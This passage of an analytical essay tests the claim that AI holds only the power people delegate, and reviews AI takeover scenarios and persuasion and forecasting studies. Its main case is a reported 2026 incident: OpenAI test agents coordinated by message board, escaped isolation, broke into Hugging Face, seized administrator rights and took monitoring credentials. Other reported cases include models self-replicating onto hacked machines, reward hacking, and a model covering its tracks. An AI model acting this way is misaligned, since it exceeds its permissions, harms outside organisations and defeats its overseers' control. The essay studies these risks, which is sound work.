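| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |

The rise is steep, but GPT-5.4 refused the task in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in only about 15% of all 82. Opus 4 already broke into the target machine in all 36 of its runs, which suggests that the machine was easy to enter. Most of the improvement in the Claude models came in the later steps of moving the files and getting the copy to run.

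None of the models in the table copied itself, either. They run on their developers' servers and could not reach their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5, whose weights anyone can download. A rogue version of Claude or GPT would first have to steal its weights from its developer and then find hardware big enough to run them. A rogue Qwen model would not have to steal its weights. One of the smaller ones, Qwen3.6-27B, produced a working copy of itself in a third of the runs it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, it spread to three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next attack. Nobody intervened after the first instruction, and the researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

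Air and colleagues acknowledge that they built the targets themselves, gave each a single weakness, and left out the firewalls and intrusion detection that a real company would have. They also told the agent which machine to attack. On the real internet, it would have to find a badly defended machine with the specialised chips that a model needs, which the researchers think would probably be the main obstacle.

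In all these runs, the model was told to replicate. The evidence on whether a model would do so unprompted comes mostly from contrived situations. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. So the inclination can appear under particular pressures, but AISI's evaluations found no sign of it arising by itself.

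Developers have meanwhile given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases. There may be good reasons for this, since a model isn't dangerous just because it can install software on a badly defended machine. But under the new rules, a rise from 6% to 81% does not by itself require either company to act.

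Self-replication is the clearest way the delegation claim could be false, because an AI that copies itself onto a stolen machine uses computing power that nobody gave it. A few stolen machines would still give the AI very little power.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith tried to estimate how likely the whole sequence is. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them. He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

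| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, doing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
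| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying them gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument bears mainly on two of these numbers. If AI systems have only the power people give them, few should be in a position to do $1 trillion of damage. If people have comparable AI, the damage should rarely grow into permanent disempowerment. The other four steps multiply to about 19.8%, so changing only these two moves the total as follows:

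| Damage above $1 trillion | Growth into permanent disempowerment | Total risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 65% | 10% | 1.3% |
| 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| 65% | 80% | 10.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 16.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 19.8% |

Someone who finds both of their claims fairly convincing might therefore end up at 0.4%, a thirteenth of Carlsmith's estimate. That would still be a serious risk when the outcome is the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Even someone certain that misaligned AI would win would reach a total of no more than 20%, because Carlsmith also doubted that people would build such systems by 2070 and that safe ones would be much harder to make. MIRI's figure of more than 90% requires near-certainty at every step, or about 98% each if spread evenly over six steps.

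Raising the probabilities of Carlsmith's first two steps to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged already gives 9.9%, so the 2022 revision doesn't have to mean that he had come to expect AI to win more often.

His reasons for choosing 40% for permanent disempowerment are more useful than the number. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is terrible but very far from the end of human control. After a disaster on that scale, he would expect product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to cut back on nuclear power. He also thinks this response could fail. Developers might train a system only to avoid lies they can detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which attempts people would catch, so visible incidents might become rarer without the systems becoming safer. And people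 may see a problem clearly and still not fix it, as with climate change.

Multiplying many steps together can distort an estimate. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's framing pushes people towards low numbers, because it asks how a catastrophe would come about and not how the world would reach a state in which catastrophe was very unlikely. Nate Soares of MIRI similarly suggested that it may be more natural to see many separate routes to disaster than a single route with many gates. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. He checked it by recasting the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak, as he partly admits, because he chose both sets of numbers.

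Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of estimate. Car insurers can count past accidents and poker players can calculate odds, but nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophe. They are right that Carlsmith's 5% has no such foundation. Carlsmith says that his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that his low and high guesses for the steps give totals from about 1% to 40%. Estimating each step is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for producing a total.

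### Two accounts of how it happens

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argued MIRI's case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Problem*, which MIRI staff wrote independently of the book and both men reviewed, reaches the same conclusion. MIRI doesn't claim to know the details of a takeover, but in the general course it describes, a superintelligence hides its abilities and intentions, makes itself "indispensable or undetectable", and strikes when it can win decisively. It then wipes people out because they might build a rival, or as a side effect of using the planet's resources for something else.

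Even in this version, people have helped the AI a good deal by the time it strikes and seizes power. MIRI says that a superintelligence buried underground without a network connection would be harmless and useless, and that developers give AI the access it needs because they want it to change the world. Businesses and governments could also come to depend on the AI, and MIRI thinks this dependence will make AI harder to shut down as time passes. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar fear about careless delegation.

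In *AI 2027*, competition drives people to hand over much more. The AI Futures Project names the AI companies themselves, the government and the military as the adopters that matter most in its scenario. The companies face little regulation and are good at using their own products, and they use AI to speed up AI research until they have superintelligence. Officials worry about AI going rogue but believe they will lose catastrophically to China if they stop.

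The story then splits into two endings, which Jon Lindsay, a critic of the whole genre, summarises in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). In "Slowdown", safety regulation leads to a benevolent AI and a wonderful future. In "Race", a wildly superintelligent AI goes on to dominate the galaxy and humanity dies out, apart from a few people it keeps like pets in office-like rooms, where they approve of whatever is happening.

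Human choices matter more in *AI 2027* than in MIRI's account. *AI 2027* has humanity survive in the version where people slow down, and in the other version the AI gains power largely through access that companies and officials granted under pressure. MIRI expects extinction whether a company or an army builds superintelligence, in a democracy or a dictatorship. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to limit access would help a lot in the *AI 2027* scenario if people followed it in time. MIRI would reply that limiting access fails once the system is smart enough, and it recommends not building superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe.

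### Resources, institutions and luck

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, compares the world to a larger chess board on which machines will one day make better moves than people. The comparison is useful in one respect, because we can be confident that the chess program Stockfish will win without knowing how. But chess players start with equal pieces, and Stockfish with only a king and three pawns would lose to a decent club player with a full set. A rogue AI would start with very little compared with the governments, companies and armies opposing it, so its early moves would have to succeed while it was weak.

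Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, argues that AI depends on land, labour, capital and institutions. He also puts the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2041 at approximately zero, which goes much further than his argument requires and looks overconfident. Narayanan and Kapoor don't share that estimate. But the dependence is real. An AI that stole $10 million would still need somebody to sell it a building, connect the electricity and deliver the chips, and it couldn't sue a supplier who kept the money and sent nothing. Much of money's power comes from the legal system, which a rogue AI could use only by pretending to be a person or a company, or by finding people to act for it. Carlsmith considers both, and thinks a system might hide behind a shell company. Each person or company it relied on would give someone another chance to discover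 it.

Lindsay also quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". Lindsay argues that people supply the goals and values in war, and that AI can't take over that work. This is a fair point about armies that use AI, but it is less convincing against the takeover argument, since Stockfish wins at chess without caring about it. MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean only that a system keeps changing the world in ways that produce a particular long-term outcome, and a system could do that without caring about anything.

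Luck may be the hardest of the three for intelligence to overcome. Narayanan and Kapoor have low expectations of AI in political forecasting because they think humans already perform near the limit set by chance. Their critics at the AI Futures Project accept that some limit exists but see no reason why it should be at the human level, because forecasters have kept improving since the 1980s. Even if the critics are right, a plan that needs ten independent steps to go well, each with a 90% chance, succeeds only about 35% of the time. An AI could wait for better odds or choose a shorter plan, but if it waits, its developer may replace it with a newer model.

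## AI agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on its own computers. Nobody had asked them to do this or given them access to Hugging Face's systems. The break-in is evidence against the view that AI has only the power people give it. The strength of that evidence depends on what the agents got and how long they kept it.

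### What OpenAI gave the agents

OpenAI used ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. Each of its 898 tasks requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI turned off the safeguards it uses in its products because they would have hidden what the models could do. Most of the trouble came from an experimental model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

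Each agent worked on a virtual computer without internet access. It could install software through a service on OpenAI's internal network, using a login shared with many other agents. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but an agent could leave a file on the service for others to find. The service could also reach the internet, since it had to download the software.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, during training runs for new experimental models. On 12 May, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the software service asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. They could do this with the shared login, without breaking into anything. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and on 26 June they used another flaw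 to make themselves administrators of the service.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board in July. OpenAI had also trained the experimental model to be persistent, and its training sometimes rewarded the wrong kind of persistence. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and got its reward.

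### Inside Hugging Face

OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, after rebuilding the software service that the agents had overloaded. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from records the three researchers examined inside OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack.

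On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next day, agents exploited flaws that Hugging Face didn't know about and began running their own commands on its machines. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker, a program that processes datasets, to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 workers in all, copied four private code repositories, and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging.

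Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dated between 9 and 13 July, according to its summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Some of those actions took place on an outside cloud machine that the agents had taken over as a base. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face itself and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path.

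Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many had already worked out the hidden codes but expected the scorer to reject codes obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted the codes they had, and the attack did not improve their scores. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Even so, many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task and joined in anyway, though a few refused.

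### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that the company uses to pick out real signs of trouble from its security data flagged the activity. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July.

Hugging Face's staff then tried to reconstruct the attack with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, because a defender who submits an attacker's commands for analysis looks much like an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the log never left the company's systems. The refusals hampered the analysis but not the earlier detection of the attack. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have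 a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

OpenAI took much longer, although it had more chances.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the software service | An OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet use at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Became administrators of the service | An alert went off, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
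| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI stepped in |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected them and cut them off |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its data was affected |
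| 19 July | Became administrators of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the test |
| 20–21 July | Lost their access as OpenAI shut them out | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and said so publicly |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, without knowing that its own agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI began stopping the test 54 days after agents first got onto the internet through the software service. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The staff who responded to the June alert traced it to agents using the service as a message board, but the managers who dealt with the July outage didn't understand what the board was.

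### Access, lasting power and independence

"Power" can mean several things here, and in July they did not all occur together. Access means being able to use a system now. Lasting power means keeping control of it after its owners notice and try to take it back. An AI is independent of its developer if it can keep running after the developer tries to switch it off.

How the agents got access matters for the delegation claim. The first message board fits the claim fairly well, because OpenAI had given the agents the login they used, though it didn't expect them to use it that way. The exposed Hugging Face logins are a harder case, because their owners carelessly left them available but didn't give them to any AI. The administrator rights don't fit at all, because agents got them by finding software flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. If giving a computer to agents skilled at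 hacking counted as delegating all the access they gained, the claim would be true of any AI that runs on a computer, and it would no longer reassure anyone.

The agents lost their access at Hugging Face after the company closed the holes, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. They were harder to get rid of at OpenAI. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model found material that earlier agents had left in the software service and used it to become administrators again. Agents also took control of a research cluster that day and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Access passed from one agent to another, and no single agent held power the whole time.

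The monitoring credentials are the most worrying item on that list. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on limits that a system can't remove, and a monitor is such a limit only while the system can't access it. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents disabled the monitoring tool, and an alert from it led to their discovery.

The agents depended on OpenAI's machines. Their commands ran on other people's computers, but the model that produced the commands ran on OpenAI's, and its weights apparently stayed there. OpenAI had locked the weights down by 23 July and does not report that any agent copied them, though it doesn't explicitly rule this out. Around the start of 12 July, before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The METR team never learned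 why the agents' runs had ended. A model with a working copy elsewhere, like the open models that replicated in the Palisade experiment, would not have depended on OpenAI's machines in this way.

The agents also took much less than they might have. Hugging Face found that they had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, and found no tampering with the public models, datasets or apps on its site. The agents proposed a change to the company's source code, but it never reached the live product. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. These findings are good evidence of what these agents were trying to do, but much weaker evidence of what a system with another goal would have done with the same credentials.

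### Medicare, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

AI agents exceeded their permissions in several incidents, which makes it harder to blame one badly built test. In June, an AI agent got into a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose test agent had pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs.

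As far as is publicly known, the AIs in these cases gained access they weren't permitted to have, but none kept control of a system against its owner's will or ran where its developer couldn't reach it. These cases also can't be used to estimate how common this behaviour is, because a developer that looks hard for it and publishes what it finds will seem to have a worse problem than one that doesn't look.

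Models do not behave consistently when they exceed their permissions. Scott Alexander's *The Hugging Face Incident*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes two tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In one, Mythos came across an answer key, and a tool for reading the model's internal state showed it working out how to cover its tracks. In the other, it got onto the open internet and then posted details of how it had done so on several obscure but public websites, which a system trying to hide would be unlikely to do.

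### A normal accident?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the break-in to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that spread out of control and stalled some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. It came out before OpenAI and METR published their findings. In response to the worm, the US created an emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University, and over roughly fifteen years similar teams elsewhere learned to work together. The foundation, a US think tank, wants similar institutions for AI agents, built much faster. It fears that banning whole categories of experiment would stifle progress without making anyone secure.

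The phrase "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that some complex systems will fail even under flawless management. He thought society might have to redesign or abandon them. The foundation agrees that such failures are unavoidable but does not adopt his remedy, because it thinks society can accept the harm from some accidents and learn from them.

A separate, more optimistic claim is that security specialists already know how to prevent such accidents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating whatever runs code, granting only the permissions needed and monitoring the credentials that machines use. On this view, only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new. Narayanan and Kapoor take much the same view of the break-in.

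Much of OpenAI's evidence supports them. After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software framework it uses in ChatGPT, and found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of July's 700 attackers, or perhaps none, since most joined an attack that others had begun. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

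That last claim needs some caution, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring techniques. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. In June the monitoring worked and staff found the cause, but they let the test continue. Isolation failed too, because the agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI now says that no single control should be assumed fully robust, and that several independent controls have to overlap.

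Alexander concedes that a hacking test invites hacking, that OpenAI had removed some safeguards, that the test environment may have been badly built, and that an AI helped Hugging Face work out what had happened. He still thinks that anyone who calls the incident something other than a misaligned AI going rogue is missing the point. The agents pursued their task in a way that nobody wanted, just as the paperclip maximizer does. He also cites the economist Samuel Hammond, who defines a true rogue AI as one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that standard, the July agents were only misbehaving.

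The case is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip story, in which the robot steals on its first errand and its owners promptly switch it off and redesign it. OpenAI did switch off its agents and begin retraining its models, but this took almost eight weeks from the first unauthorised internet access. The agents' task was also a safety test, the stage at which Narayanan and Kapoor expect a bad system to have little power to do harm.

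Both interpretations of the July incidents can be right. The agents showed that an AI can gain access that nobody granted it, so the delegation claim doesn't always hold. But ordinary precautions would probably have stopped them. People who fear a takeover can accept this, because they worry about systems that hack much better than these agents did.

### Pauses, investigations and the law

OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym on 19 July and blocked it completely the next day. Its staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had made for themselves. By 23 July they reported shutting down everything running on that family of experimental models, but on 29 July they found one more version still in use. Switching off an AI requires knowing where it is running, and OpenAI took several days to find that out even on its own computers.

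OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, for its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and alignment work, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It now requires monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

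The outside investigation was unusually open for the industry, though narrow. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they used roughly $400,000 worth of computing. They had so many records that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They could not question the main model involved, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR wants deeper investigations that trace such behaviour back to particular training runs, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave her personal view that the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

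Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and said the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

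In Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to be able to turn their systems off quickly in an emergency. OpenAI could have stopped its test at any time that summer, but its staff considered doing so on 27 June and decided there was no need.

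## People working with AI compared with AI alone

Hugging Face used its own AI to respond to OpenAI's agents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a contest with a rogue AI to look something like this, with AI on both sides and people on only one. Their case has depended more on that expectation since July 2026, because the agents showed that an AI can sometimes get access nobody gave it.

### Why a team should match its own AI

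The parity claim is that an AI acting alone has no edge over people who use AI. It rests on the view in *AI Snake Oil* that people get their power from technology, so better AI makes them stronger. Lee adds in his newsletter, *Understanding AI*, that the fear of a takeover depends on most AI systems being on one side and most people on the other, which he sees little reason to expect.

The idea that good AI will check bad AI is older than the book. When Sam Altman and Elon Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015, they told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence was to give AI to as many people as possible, and Altman expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the abilities that make AI dangerous in criminals' hands also make it useful for catching them. Both arguments mainly concerned people who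 misuse AI. One of Lee's readers criticised the book's version by likening it to the argument that a good guy with a gun will stop a bad one.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't put the argument in symbols, but it is easier to test that way. Let T be the best result that people with an AI can get at some task, A the result their AI would get alone, and R the result the rogue AI would get. People can always let their AI decide, so T can't be lower than A. If their AI is as good as the rogue one, A is at least as high as R, and so:

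T ≥ A ≥ R

If people also contribute something that their AI lacks, the team comes out ahead.

This assumes four things. People must have AI as good as the rogue system, which depends on who can get the best models. They must know when to defer to their AI. They must have time to act, since decisions take longer when they pass through a person. And their AI must stay loyal to them.

Knowing when to defer to an AI is hard. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right, and a manager overrules it ten times. If she picks out exactly the ten mistakes, the team scores 100. If she overrules ten answers at random, she will on average correct one mistake and spoil nine good answers, for a score of 82. She has to be right in more than half of her interventions to improve the score. Now suppose a new version gets 99 right and she still overrules ten. Even if she catches its only mistake,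 she spoils nine good answers and the team scores 91. Overruling the AI as often as before does more harm because the AI now makes fewer mistakes.

The manager could avoid the loss by approving everything. T would then equal A, in line with the argument, but she would have very little control.

### Chess, hotel reviews and diagnoses

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concedes that in chess, a person paired with a program already "can hardly do better than simply deferring" to it. This doesn't refute the parity claim, since someone who copies Stockfish's moves plays as well as Stockfish. But the person adds nothing, and when each side has one minute for all its moves, the time spent copying could lose the game.

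Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the machines' advantage to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. That approach is sensible for reactors, but a rogue AI might actively look for the parts people forgot to automate.

Outside chess, people working with AI have often done worse than the better of the two would have done alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone but did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Compared with the better of the two, combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt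 when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

So the hotel-review teams could have done at least as well as the AI alone (T ≥ A), but they did worse. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and much of the AI in them was far weaker than a current chatbot, so the size of the loss is out of date. The pattern worries me mainly because more tasks will become like the hotel reviews as AI gets better than people at more of them.

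*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) found the same thing with a newer model. In the trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it mostly failed to take advantage of its ability.

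People can gain from AI without catching up with it. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of tests by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment in which 991 people forecast 24% to 28% more accurately with a GPT-4 Turbo assistant. This supports the book's point that AI strengthens people, but it can't show that they matched an AI alone, because the experiment compared them with people who lacked the assistant.

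### Persuading people

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human abilities leads them to predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The humans in this comparison may work in teams and use simple automated tools, so any test of the predictions would need to allow for both. The prediction about persuasion matters a good deal because they say that control is much more tractable if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern.

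The largest test so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. They compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat.

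The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the best tenth. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, and paid them for about eight hours of research each. They also hired professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The best performers among these groups won up to £1,000.

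| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in ratings (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and could check what the AI would have written at any point. Their results improved by one point, which was within the range of chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

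Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

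This counts against the view that speed seldom matters. The AI's advantage in a chat about British policy apparently came from how much it could write in the time available, though few people would have expected speed to matter there as it does in chess or reactor control.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked about Save the Children with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

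More than a year before these results, Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted this sort of evidence. Their essay discusses an earlier evaluation in which some participants only said whether they believed a claim, and others gave up a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people lose nothing by believing a claim and often give to charity voluntarily, so neither test shows that AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. By that standard, none of the four experiments tested persuasion against self-interest, so the results don't refute the prediction as worded.

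The experiments do contradict a broader reading, that trained people are already about as persuasive as anything can be. The AI moved ratings 50% more than trained debaters did. A rogue AI also might seldom need to persuade people to act against what they see as their own interest. The agent that pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code presented it as a contribution to his project. A manager who raises a purchasing agent's limit thinks she is saving money. In both cases the request looks harmless to the person deciding, so it is more like a request for a £1 donation than the essay's wording suggests.

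The effects faded over the following months. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the first three experiments to rate the proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the AI no longer had a detectable effect on giving. This is reassuring about elections held months later, but much less so about a payment someone approves during the conversation. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. A colleague they had known for years might have been more persuasive than any debater, and a rogue AI would first have to reach the people it wanted to persuade.

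Another reason not to count the result against the parity claim itself is that the debaters were people without AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send AI-written text. If the debaters had been free to paste in the AI's replies, they could presumably have matched it, as a chess player can match Stockfish by copying its moves.

### Forecasting events

Forecasting is easier to test, because events eventually show who was right. The essay's claim, as worded, allows for teams, and Metaculus (2026) came closest to testing it. Between January and April 2026, ten of its professional forecasters answered 99 questions that leading bots also answered. Metaculus combined each side's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, and compared the two. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

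| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The professionals still won, but the margin in 2026 was too small to rule out chance. Nine of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. On this evidence, AI had not outperformed a trained team, though it had closed nearly all of the gap in a year. The test also matches the prediction only loosely. Its questions covered Tesla's deliveries and OpenAI's plans to go public as well as geopolitics, and the professionals' result was the median of ten forecasts, not a forecast they reached by arguing with each other.

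On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Entrants in the seasonal contest, which is open to people and bots, forecast things such as the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning AI, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

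The result is striking, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because the human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, they compete as individuals, and the questions resolve within four months. If anything, the Cup bears more directly on the parity claim, because human forecasters already use AI for research and some of those who lost to the bots had probably used it, although nobody has published how much.

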